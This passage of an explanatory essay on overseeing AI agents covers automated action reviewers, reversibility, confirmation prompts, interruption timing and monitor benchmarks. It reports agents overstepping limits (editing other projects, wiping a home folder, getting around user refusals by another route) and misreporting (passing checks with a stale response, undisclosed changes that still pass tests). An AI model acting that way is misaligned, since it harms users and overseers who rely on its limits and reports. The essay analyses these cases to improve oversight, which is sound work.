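Ji, Li and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. The benchmark contains only the kind of case that Anthropic had found hardest, in which the reviewer must decide how much the user's words permit. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, so the figures may no longer hold. But they suggest that clarifying questions help the reviewer as well as the agent, because an answer such as "archive, don't delete" leaves the reviewer less to guess.

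A reviewer can also lack information about the action itself. The same cleanup command may delete only temporary files in one folder but source code in another, depending on the script it starts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that first runs each command in a sandbox and records what changed. A model then compares the changes with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

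In tests inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's own reviewer with Caper, while keeping the same models, reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0% on 682 programming tasks. On another 102 tasks, where the command's text gave no hint of the damage it would do, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The reviewing model in these tests came from OpenAI, so the figures for auto mode don't describe the product Anthropic's customers use.

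Further tests in the researchers' own software suggest that giving the reviewing model better information matters more than making it stricter. The model blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks without the record of changes, but only 1.0% with it. The method works for files because the software can restore them, but it can't try out a payment or an email to a client and then take it back.

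### The user's decision or the vendor's

The argument for automated review is that many users approve prompts without reading them and others switch the checks off, so a reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous commands is a large improvement on both. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, accepted this argument in August 2026, though he pointed out that 11% still get through and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

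Michael and Roesner object that automated reviewers often give users little insight or control. Their strongest example is the email draft that the Claude chatbot created without asking, because they found no way to turn off such automatic approvals without blocking the tool. They distinguish this from Claude Code's auto mode, which users can switch on and off. Codex also had a setting for its reviewer, but that setting applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't leave file edits to the reviewer and decide about emails herself.

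Publishing the rules partly addresses this objection. Claude Code can display its default list of blocked actions, and OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets users change it. But a policy describes only what the reviewer should consider, so users can't tell from it whether the reviewer will treat "clear out my inbox" as permission to delete 200 messages.

The vendor also decides which errors to accept. In March, the fast filter alone would have missed 6.6% of the real overreach instead of 17%, but would also have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic chose fewer interruptions, which suits most programming, but someone whose agent makes payments might prefer the stricter version. The vendor can change that balance later, and Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers, so that new sessions start with manual approval.

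Users remain responsible for the actions a second model approves for them. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," the cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck. A user can reasonably accept that responsibility for edits she can undo. It is harder to justify holding her responsible for a message to her client that she never saw and that a model approved after misreading her request.

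### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan, so an agent that screens applications for an employer would probably count, while an assistant that books one person's trip normally would not.

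The Article requires oversight by natural persons, so an automated reviewer can't be the overseer, but it could be part of a system that a person oversees. The Article does not require approval of every action, and the measures it does require depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. An employer could argue that its staff oversee an agent effectively if they set its limits, decide the difficult cases, inspect its work and can stop it at any time.

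That argument is weak if people see only what the reviewer escalates. In auto mode, a person may not be notified until the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row, and she never sees wrongly approved actions through this route. The employer would probably need to send rejections of applicants straight to a person and have someone check a sample of the approved actions. Sending every prompt to a person might not satisfy the Article either, if that person approves nearly all of them without reading them.

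Courts haven't had a chance to settle this because the duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

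## Confirming the actions that cannot be undone

Some programmers let a second model approve their agent's code edits but still check every outgoing email themselves, because they can restore a file in seconds but can't take back an email. If the software sorted all actions by whether they can be undone, it could ask only about the few that can't. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 415 calls of the Lisbon trip would include about three.

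### Sorting actions by what could go wrong

A useful sort considers how much harm a wrong action would do, how fully and cheaply the user could undo it, whether it affects anyone else, and whether it belongs to the task she set. The Lisbon trip might then look like this:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can she undo it? | Others affected | Part of the task? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Almost none | Nothing to undo | No | Yes | Go ahead |
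| Archive 200 messages | A few minutes | Yes | No | Yes | Go ahead, mention it in the summary |
| Delete 200 messages for good | Possibly hours of work | No | Perhaps | Unclear | Archive them instead |
| Move an internal meeting | Small | Mostly | Colleagues | Yes | Go ahead and tell her |
| Book a hotel with free cancellation | Small | Yes, until the deadline | No | Yes | Go ahead within the €900 |
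| Buy a non-refundable flight | Up to €412 | No | No | Yes | Confirm |
| Move the client meeting | Perhaps a client | Not once the client has read the notice | The client | Yes, but she may prefer to phone in | Confirm |
| Send her itinerary to a colleague | Loss of privacy | No | The colleague | No | Block |

These answers matter in different ways and can't be added into a single score. An action outside the task needs new authority from the user, even if it looks harmless. Within the task, a loss can be irreversible but too small to ask about, such as a €2 metro ticket. The user has already authorised a flight, so the agent asks about the €412 ticket to catch a wrong date or airport. The agent should be more careful when an action affects other people, because the user can't accept the inconvenience on her client's behalf and may need the client's cooperation to put things right.

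OpenAI used a similar sort for Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company graded tasks and actions by the possible harm to the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse the result. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 everyday tasks such as purchases and email management. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

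- an email to the wrong recipient;
- two cases of removing labels from many emails at once;
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date;
- a wrong item in a food delivery.

With five cases in 100 tasks, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%, and newer models make fewer errors, so the kinds of error are more informative than the rate. The user can put labels back on her emails only if she knows which emails had them. She can correct the date of a reminder in seconds, but she may not notice the error until she has missed a dose. Whether she can undo an action therefore depends on the kind of action, whether a record of the earlier state survives, and whether she finds out in time.

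### Making an action safer instead of asking about it

If the software can make a mistake cheap to reverse, it may not have to ask at all. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, recommend that actions a user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those she approves beforehand. A designer has several ways to achieve this:

| Method | On the Lisbon trip | What it can't undo |
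|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes to the client, and the user sends the message | Nothing has happened yet, but she still has to read it |
| Delayed sending | The mail program holds each message for ten minutes | An error she notices after eleven |
| Version history | The calendar keeps its earlier state | What colleagues did because of the wrong version |
| Isolated workspace | The agent sorts a copy of the inbox, and the software applies the result later | Anything that left the workspace, such as data sent to a website |
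| Narrow credentials | The agent's access lets it archive but not delete, and its card stops at €900 | Mistakes within those limits |

A ten-minute delay before sending doesn't help a user who is in a meeting for an hour. The mail program could hold a message that isn't urgent until she is back at her desk.

Version history protects her only if the agent can't erase it, so the agent should not have credentials that give access to the backups, as the agent at PocketOS reportedly did.

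An agent working in a sandbox, an isolated workspace, can destroy only the files the sandbox lets it change. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases where they had given it full access without a sandbox. The model was trying to change a setting for a temporary folder and wiped the user's entire home folder by mistake.

Relying on the agent to undo its own changes is less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training a model to reverse its changes after a long session while leaving the user's work alone. On deliberately difficult sessions, the model scored 0.18 out of 1 for reversing its changes perfectly and 0.53 for preserving the user's work. These scores were much better than those of GPT-5.3-Codex (0.01 and 0.08), but far too low to depend on. A copy saved before the agent starts is more reliable, although restoring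 the whole copy also discards whatever the user has changed since.

None of these methods can undo a disclosure. If the agent types a passport number into the wrong website, the site's owner has it. The user can sometimes make leaked information worthless by changing a password or cancelling a card, but not if the agent has revealed a medical diagnosis or the fact that her flat will be empty until Friday night. The software has to keep such information away from the agent or ask the user before the agent shares it.

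### Agents that work through the screen

When an agent calls a mail service's "delete" function, the software can check the function's name. A browser agent works from screenshots by clicking, typing and scrolling, so the software around it may register only a click at some point on the screen. Chen and colleagues point out that a click carries little meaning by itself but can confirm a destructive operation. The model often has to recognise on its own that the next click will, for example, buy a ticket, and stop before making it.

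Operator handled actions in five ways, depending on the risk:

- It searched for products and went to the checkout page without asking.
- It asked for confirmation before it completed a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event.
- On certain websites, such as email services, it worked only while the user watched. This "watch mode" paused the agent when she became inactive or left the page.
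- It handed control to the user when a site needed a password or payment details. OpenAI says that Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what she typed.
- It refused some tasks altogether, including bank transactions and buying or selling shares.

If the user takes over to log in, the agent doesn't see the password, but it can then use everything the account allows. How often an agent refuses risky tasks also depends on the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers Operator's successor, reports that the new agent correctly refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for the last version of Operator. A login without permission to make transfers would have blocked all the transfers.

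Watch mode removes most of the benefit of delegating. ChatGPT agent turned watch mode on for the rest of the task once it entered a sensitive site, such as the user's email account. On the Lisbon trip, she would have to watch while the agent opened and filed 200 messages.

Watching an agent also doesn't catch everything. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents on 16 kinds of manipulative web design, such as boxes ticked in advance. One agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was asked to subscribe to a content creator. A misleading question made it look necessary to accept personalised advertising, and the agent did so without checking with the user. In a second phase, people supervised an agent in a simple version of watch mode and could approve or veto its actions. Supervision helped avoid the manipulation, but it narrowed people's attention and added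 to their mental load, and they and the agent still fell for some of the designs. The advertising example also shows that an agent can disclose a user's information through a control that nobody would list among the high-risk actions.

### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI uses confirmation recall to measure how reliably its agents ask before acting. This is the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent requests it. OpenAI tested the first version of Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. It repeated the test in May 2025, when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3 (OpenAI, 2025).

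| Agent | Overall or general score | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |

In these tests, the agents almost always asked before a payment or an important message, and they asked in more than nine out of ten cases overall, though OpenAI has since released newer models. The scores in the first column don't show a trend, because the tests changed. In July 2025, OpenAI gave the two versions of Operator 90.8% and 92.1%, about one or two points below the scores it had published earlier. It also said that limitations of the test made the 91% for ChatGPT agent an underestimate. The 2026 score comes from another new version of the test.

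An agent with 94% recall can still miss a confirmation fairly often over a whole task. If a trip includes three ordinary actions that need confirmation, and the misses are independent, the agent will skip at least one confirmation on about one trip in six.

Recall also doesn't account for unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI checks for needless confirmation requests in a general sample of conversations, but those results don't measure how often an agent interrupts someone who is booking a trip.

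A more serious gap is that the test ends when the agent asks, so it doesn't measure whether users catch the mistake. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, which is close to the 92% of cases in which Operator asked. That estimate would be right if users caught nearly every mistake they were asked about. If they caught only 13.6%, like the testers who saw a dangerous command, confirmations would stop about one mistake in eight. The real effect may lie in between, because a single purchase is probably easier to judge than a shell command.

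Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It instead trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written policy supplied with its instructions, so OpenAI can correct problems quickly and developers can adjust the rules. For example, a travel company could require confirmation for every cancellation but not for making a refundable booking. At launch, users could not change the policy. For payments, a hold enforced by the surrounding software remains safer than a written policy.

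### Where practitioners draw the line

The survey by Salerno and colleagues shows which requests people themselves treat as risky. Of the 115 software practitioners, 107 answered the questions about permissions:

| Attitude | Request or condition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | The agent only reads | 98.1% |
| More likely to allow | It works in an isolated or controlled environment | 82.2% |
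| More likely to allow | The scope of access is clearly limited | 81.3% |
| Less likely to allow | It wants to delete files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to allow | The request doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never allow | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never allow | Full administrator rights over the computer | 56.1% |
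| Would never allow | Deletion | 23.4% |

These boundaries largely match the sorting of actions by harm, reversibility and fit. People disagree more about deletion than about sensitive data, perhaps because backups can restore deleted files. One interviewee relied on backups and version control but, after an agent asked to delete the whole C drive, still preferred to delete things personally.

More than half of the respondents would rule out the Lisbon trip because the agent needs the user's email. Programming agents rarely need it, so we may learn little from these answers about people who want a travel assistant. Salerno and colleagues also recruited through their own contacts and online communities. People may state stricter limits than they keep to when they are busy, and one interviewee described hardly reviewing anything when under pressure to deliver.

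Limits on access don't keep an agent to its task. Another interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project. It changed others too, because it had permission to edit them. An AI travel agent with access to the whole calendar could likewise rearrange next month's meetings, so a separate check is needed to confirm that each action fits the task.

### What a confirmation should contain

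One of OpenAI's examples of Operator's confirmations involved deleting all the emails under a label. Operator told the user that it had selected them and asked, "Should I proceed?" The user could not tell from this message how many emails would be deleted or whether they would go to a bin first.

A programmer's tool might ask about the client meeting even less helpfully:

> Allow calendar.update_event (ID 8841)?
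>
> Approve / Deny

A better prompt for the same action would give the user what she needs to decide:

> **Move Thursday's 2 p.m. meeting with Ana Ribeiro to Monday at 10 a.m.?**
>
> Affects: Ana Ribeiro (client) and one of her colleagues. Both will get an email immediately.
>
> Agent's reason: the meeting overlaps with the opening session in Lisbon.
>
> Undo: you can move the meeting back, but you can't withdraw the email.
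>
> Move it / Not this change, suggest another / Leave client meetings alone on this trip

The first line of the confirmation gives the effect in plain words. The software should take the date, time and names from the tool call itself, because an agent's description can differ from what it is about to do. It should also cancel the approval if any of the details change before the action runs. A fare can rise while the user is reading, and Chen and colleagues warn that even after a short delay, an agent can click on something different from what it checked.

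Only the agent can supply the reason for an action, so the confirmation prompt labels it as the agent's. The reason helps the user judge whether the action fits her task and quickly notice if the agent has confused two sessions. But a well-written reason can also persuade her to approve something she shouldn't, so it should appear below the facts about the action.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether and how the user can reverse the action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult. For archiving, the prompt might include "Restore from the archive at any time". A user who sees this can reasonably decide faster.

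The separate refusals address a problem that one of their interviewees had with OpenAI's Codex. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and it wasn't clear whether that route respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to look for an alternative. A user who refuses a flight because it leaves at 6 a.m. expects the agent to find a later one. But if she refuses to let it open her password file, she probably doesn't want it to get the password from an old email either.

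With a single "Deny" button, the agent has to guess whether the user meant "not this change", which blocks one call and invites another proposal, or "leave client meetings alone", which sets a rule for the rest of the trip. That rule has to cover the outcome as well as the tool. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent could get around a restriction by having somebody else take the forbidden action. Here, it could ask the client's assistant to move the meeting. The software would have to block messages asking to reschedule client meetings as well as changes in the calendar, and recognising such messages may require a model's judgment.

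Salerno and colleagues based these recommendations on what practitioners told them and did not test a prompt built this way. The longer prompt gives the user better information but takes longer to read, and after 50 of them she might skip straight to the buttons. It suits the three or so irreversible actions of the Lisbon trip much better than the 200 messages.

### When small steps add up

Sorting actions one by one can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose the user lets the agent spend up to €25 at a time without asking. It pays €18 for a seat, €24 for a suitcase, €22 for a lounge, €20 for a transfer and €16 for insurance. The agent has then spent €100 without asking the user once.

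The same happens with errors. If each of the 400 calls for the inbox has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing lasting damage, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. Reversible mistakes can also take a long time to fix when there are many of them. Restoring one misfiled message may take ten seconds, but restoring 200 takes over half an hour, and the user has to find them first.

One answer is a cumulative limit. The software keeps running totals for the task, such as money spent, items deleted, outside people contacted and personal details given to each recipient, and prompts the user before an action that would take any total past its limit. With a limit of €50 on extras, the agent could buy the seat and the suitcase for €42, but it would have to ask before buying the €22 lounge pass. The prompt should list all three purchases and the new total of €64. If it showed only the lounge pass,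 the user would judge that purchase on its own, and the limit would achieve little. Shavit and colleagues propose a related limit on time, after which the agent stops until a person has reviewed its work and authorised it to continue.

The earlier rule of thumb can help set a limit for routine actions if the software adds up the expected losses of a batch. If each filed message has a 0.5% chance of being wrong and an error loses the user two minutes, the expected loss is 0.01 minutes per message. A one-minute review in which she notices 90% of errors then saves as much time as it takes once the batch reaches about 111 messages. She is unlikely to check that many subject lines properly in a minute, though, so the software would have to group the messages by sender and put the unusual ones first.

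A cumulative limit can fail if the total resets too often. An agent allowed €50 per task could spend €1,500 in a month of daily tasks, so the user may need a monthly limit as well. The total also has to include every session and every helper agent working for her, or together they could exceed the limit. If the limit is too low, she will again have to answer frequent prompts.

Limiting the number of personal details an agent can share won't prevent some harms. An agent selling a user's old bicycle might give the buyer, a stranger, the user's address, then mention that she is travelling, and later say that she returns on Friday night. Each detail is harmless in the right context, but together they reveal when her home will be empty. A limit of five details would allow all three. Catching this would require a rule about that combination, or an automated reviewer that can see everything the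 agent has already told the buyer.

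## Timing interruptions and supervising without constant approval

Even a well-written prompt about the client meeting can arrive while the user is writing her report, so she has to stop, answer and find her place again. The rule of thumb for asking uses a single value, c, for this disruption, but c depends on when the question arrives. An agent can lower c by waiting for a better moment to ask.

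### What an interruption costs

Researchers have measured how interruptions affect time, errors and stress, with mixed results. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes Cardiff University research on a seven-step computer task. After an interruption of only five seconds, people took longer than normal on the next step because they had to work out where they were and what they had planned to do.

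*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) reviews studies that found larger effects. In one set of experiments, people interrupted by notifications during a task took up to 27% longer, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as anxious. Other studies found that people took 10 to 25 minutes to resume interrupted work. That range probably includes time spent on other things first, so a one-line question from an agent need not delay them as long.

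In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German students, answered emails as the personnel manager of a company. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question, either about personnel or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on another topic |
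|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The first row leaves out the time people spent on the interruptions, so it doesn't show that interruptions save time overall. Mark and colleagues suggest that people worked faster and wrote less to make up for the time they expected to lose. This came with more stress and frustration after only about 20 minutes, and the experiment can't show whether people would adapt over a working day. It also didn't measure how long people took to resume their work, although popular articles often credit Mark's research with a figure of 23 minutes.

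A company that tracked only its employees' speed and errors could conclude that an agent's prompts do no harm. The topic of the questions made no clear difference to speed or stress. A question about the Lisbon trip may disturb the user just as much when she is working on her travel budget as when she is working on something unrelated.

### Better and worse moments

The timing of an interruption does seem to matter. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one unit of activity ended and the next began. The researchers expected interruptions to be least disruptive at boundaries that most people recognised, such as just after someone corrects a spelling mistake, and most disruptive in the middle of an action, such as typing.

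Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications. During most tasks, a news story filled the screen and they had to choose a title for it. Annoyance was 56% higher at the predicted worst moments than at the best ones, and frustration was 49% higher. (The paper's introduction instead describes the 56% as a reduction from worst to best, which would be a larger difference.) People also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments.

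Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them, but the log recorded only whole seconds and could have missed small differences. In the video task, interruptions at the worst moment also covered a clip that people were trying to watch. This experiment is therefore better evidence that good timing reduces annoyance than that it saves time, though Iqbal and Bailey cite later studies in which people also resumed their work faster.

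In those studies, an experimenter decided when to interrupt. Oasis, a system that Iqbal and Bailey built, tries to find the right moment automatically by detecting small, medium and large breaks in the user's work. For a programmer, a small break might be switching from editing code to testing it, a medium one switching to another file in the same project, and a large one switching to a music player. Each application specifies which size of break its notification should wait for. Interruptions are less disruptive at larger breaks, but the user may have to wait longer for one.

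When the same researchers tested the system in 2008, people were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications arrived immediately. The software detected breaks reasonably well but did poorly at telling their sizes apart. An agent that relied on it could mistake a short pause for the end of a task, and it would also need permission to monitor the user's activity in other programs.

### Four ways to interrupt someone

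McFarlane, who studied how software should interrupt people, distinguished four methods. Applied to the question about the client meeting, they look like this:

| Method | When the question reaches the user | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it arises, and she must answer at once | The agent gets a quick answer | It cuts into whatever she is doing |
| Negotiated | A small sign appears, and she opens the question when she likes | She can finish her thought first | She may leave it too long |
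| Mediated | Software decides when she seems free | She doesn't have to manage the questions | The software can misjudge the moment |
| Scheduled | At fixed times, such as 11 a.m. and 4 p.m. | She knows when to expect questions | An urgent question may come too late |

The benefits and drawbacks in the table follow from how the methods work. In McFarlane's experiments, none of the four methods was best on every performance measure, but people did well when they could negotiate the start of an interruption.

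Achloptas and Horvitz study bounded deferral, in which software holds an alert while the user is busy but delivers it after a set time even if she is still busy. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, by Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, describes this as accepting a bounded delay in return for less disruption. The delay can be short. For two people whose activity the researchers examined closely, a less disruptive moment came on average 11 seconds after an alert for one and 101 seconds for the other. Two people are too few to set a general limit, but many of an agent's questions could wait two minutes without harm.

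### Three questions and one interruption

An agent has an advantage over an email alert, because it can do something useful while it waits. Suppose the user delegates the Lisbon trip at 9 a.m. and goes back to her report. By 9:50, the agent has three questions:

| Question | Arises at | Answer needed by | If she doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should it move Thursday's client meeting, or will she join by phone? | 9:10 | 5 p.m., to give the client fair notice | Leave the meeting where it is |
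| May it spend €940 in total to get a hotel beside the venue? | 9:25 | 11 a.m., when the hotel releases the room | Book a less convenient hotel with free cancellation, for a total of €880 |
| Should it archive 12 newsletters that she sometimes reads? | 9:50 | No deadline | Leave them in the inbox |

The agent could handle them as follows:

1. **9:10.** It holds the question about the meeting and searches for hotels.
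2. **9:25.** It holds the question about the hotel as well, and sorts the inbox, which doesn't depend on either answer.
3. **10:15.** The user finishes a section of her report and opens her email. The first two questions appear together.
4. **10:45.** If she hasn't paused by now, the question about the hotel appears anyway, so that she has 15 minutes to answer it.
5. **11:00.** If she still hasn't answered, the agent books the hotel within her budget.
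6. **End of the task.** The newsletters go into the summary.

If an interruption takes three minutes of the user's time in the middle of a paragraph and one minute at a break, asking all three questions as they arose would take nine minutes. The schedule takes one, plus the time to read the questions. These figures are invented, but most of the saving comes from interrupting her less often, not from finding the perfect moment. It also helps to ask the two questions together, because if she decides to phone in from Lisbon, she may be willing to pay more for a hotel room close enough to use for the call.

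Her silence doesn't count as approval for the €940 hotel, so the default stays within €900. The default should also be easy to change later, so the cheaper hotel needs free cancellation.

Delaying questions can also cause problems. A question that the user sees, puts off and then gets again interrupts her twice. A long batch would bring back the habit of approving without reading, so the agent should show two or three questions at a time and leave out those whose default is good enough. While it waits, it should choose work that doesn't depend on the answers. If it moved the internal meetings around a client meeting whose date was still open, it might have to move them all again.

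### When several agents have questions

A user with five agents could get five questions at the same break, because each agent's software detects the break independently. The agents therefore need a shared queue. Questions with deadlines should come first, but the order of the rest also matters because some agents will be idle until they get an answer.

A standard rule from scheduling theory is to divide the harm from each minute's delay by the number of minutes the question takes to answer, and to start with the question that has the highest result. Suppose a programming agent has stopped until the user reviews its plan. Each minute of delay does 2 units of harm and the review takes ten minutes, so the result is 0.2. Delaying the travel agent's question does only 1 unit of harm per minute, but the user can answer it in one minute, so the result is 1. If she reviews the plan first, the total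 harm is 10 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 31 units. If she answers the travel question first, it is 1 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 23 units.

The rule assumes that the estimates are accurate and that she gives each question the time it needs. If each agent sets its own urgency, a badly designed one could keep putting its questions first. The shared software should calculate urgency where it can, from facts such as when a hotel releases a room. It should also name the agent and the task at the top of each question, since a user who moves between five tasks can easily confuse them.

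### From approving actions to watching the work

Better timing makes questions less disruptive, but many users of programming agents stop approving individual actions and step in only when they see a problem. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns.

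On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and argues against rules that require people to approve every action.

Some evidence suggests that less intervention can accompany better results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded. The model and the product also improved during those months, so employees may have intervened less because Claude Code was succeeding more, rather than the reverse.

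### What the Claude Code figures can't show

The interruption rate doesn't measure how good the supervision was. Suppose 10 turns in 100 contain something the user would want to stop. One user interrupts nine of those ten. Another interrupts none of them, but interrupts nine harmless turns because the agent seems slow. Both users have an interruption rate of 9%.

People's reasons for interrupting suggest that both kinds of interruption are common. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, they already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or add context in about 3% of turns (32% of the 9% they interrupt), though nobody knows how many turns needed it.

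The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% may also come more from a change in how users object than from closer attention. New users can refuse a bad command at the approval prompt, so they don't need to interrupt. Under automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to object. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged nearly five a day. People who disliked working this way may have left before reaching that number. The experienced users' behaviour is weak evidence of what someone who uses a travel assistant twice a year would do.

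Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before release. The user has no similar way to check whether her client minded the new date.

### Why watching is hard

Half of Claude Code's turns lasted no more than about 45 seconds, which is short enough for almost anyone to watch. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Users have little reason to keep watching an agent that works alone for that long.

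Researchers studying automation in fields such as aviation and process control anticipated this problem. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argues that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to monitor the system and deal with rare failures. People are bad at watching for rare events, a difficulty psychologists study as "vigilance". They also lose practice at the work, so they are less prepared to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who have only been monitoring a system are slower to notice that something has gone wrong and to regain control.

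Among other things, they lose situation awareness, which Sun and colleagues describe as noticing what happened, understanding what it means and anticipating what may follow. On the Lisbon trip, the user might see the agent move a meeting, but she also has to understand that the client will get an email and foresee that the new date clashes with the client's holiday. The list of calls scrolling past on her screen only helps her notice that the meeting moved.

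Even a supervisor with approval fatigue has to answer a permission prompt before the agent continues. If she is watching the agent instead and her mind wanders, it carries on, so watching suits only work that she can undo.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

In the second phase of Tang and colleagues' study of manipulative web design, 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and closely supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. They supervised by watching recordings of Operator at work, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement.

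The paper reports that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent, but its results show this in only ten. People were more likely to fall for it in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided it either way.

Much of the advantage probably came from the agent. Tang and colleagues deliberately chose Operator because it had done best of six agents in the first phase, when it worked alone. It had then avoided 11 of the 16 designs without help, and on those, people who supervised it avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on average. In the other five tasks, Operator had stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which left the decision to a person:

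| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information disguised as unimportant | 20% | 33% |

Supervisors averaged only 54% in these five tasks. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so one person can change it by nine points, but the difference from 98% is large. It suggests that an agent that correctly hands over a difficult decision may give it to someone who will get it wrong about half the time.

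People also avoided some manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This kept them safe but left the task unfinished. They noticed less of what was on the page while supervising, and reported no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two panels, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

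These people were in a session of about an hour and had nothing else to do. A user who is writing a report while her agent books a hotel will probably notice even less. Showing her the best three hotels may help more than letting her watch the agent pick one.

### Choices the agent never mentioned

If the user doesn't watch the work, she has to find the agent's questionable choices afterwards. A second model could search the record for her, but none of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested did this reliably on 100 real programming sessions. Those sessions are one part of their benchmark, AgentMonBench, published in October 2026. The researchers planted the errors in the other two parts, so they know exactly what a good review should find.

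In the first of these, the researchers removed 484 requirements from the written descriptions of 100 programs. The reviewing model had to find the decisions in the code that the description no longer specified, such as how to score an unanswered question. The best model scored 0.56 out of 1 for identifying the missing requirements.

In the second, the researchers left the descriptions alone and changed five behaviours in each program. For example, a program that should count only exact answers might now accept answers with a similar meaning. They checked that the program still passed its existing tests after each change. Models that reviewed the programs without help scored between 0.13 and 0.69 for understanding what had changed. An agent could therefore truthfully report that all tests had passed even though it had changed what the results mean.

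Evidence was harder to find in long records. On the real sessions, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest records, but only 42% of the longest. Sun and colleagues built software that groups the record into linked activities, each with a pointer to its source, which raised the figure for the longest records by about 11 percentage points. Even with this software, the reviewer still misses a great deal on the long tasks that people are least likely to watch.

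The researchers then added the method to Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of an outside service had passed because it reused an old response instead of testing the live connection. Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks on its own, but it did with the added review. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the method, so the results don't show how often it would work. An agent that books travel could make a similar mistake by confirming a hotel's cancellation terms from a page it had saved the week before.

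### What a summary should contain

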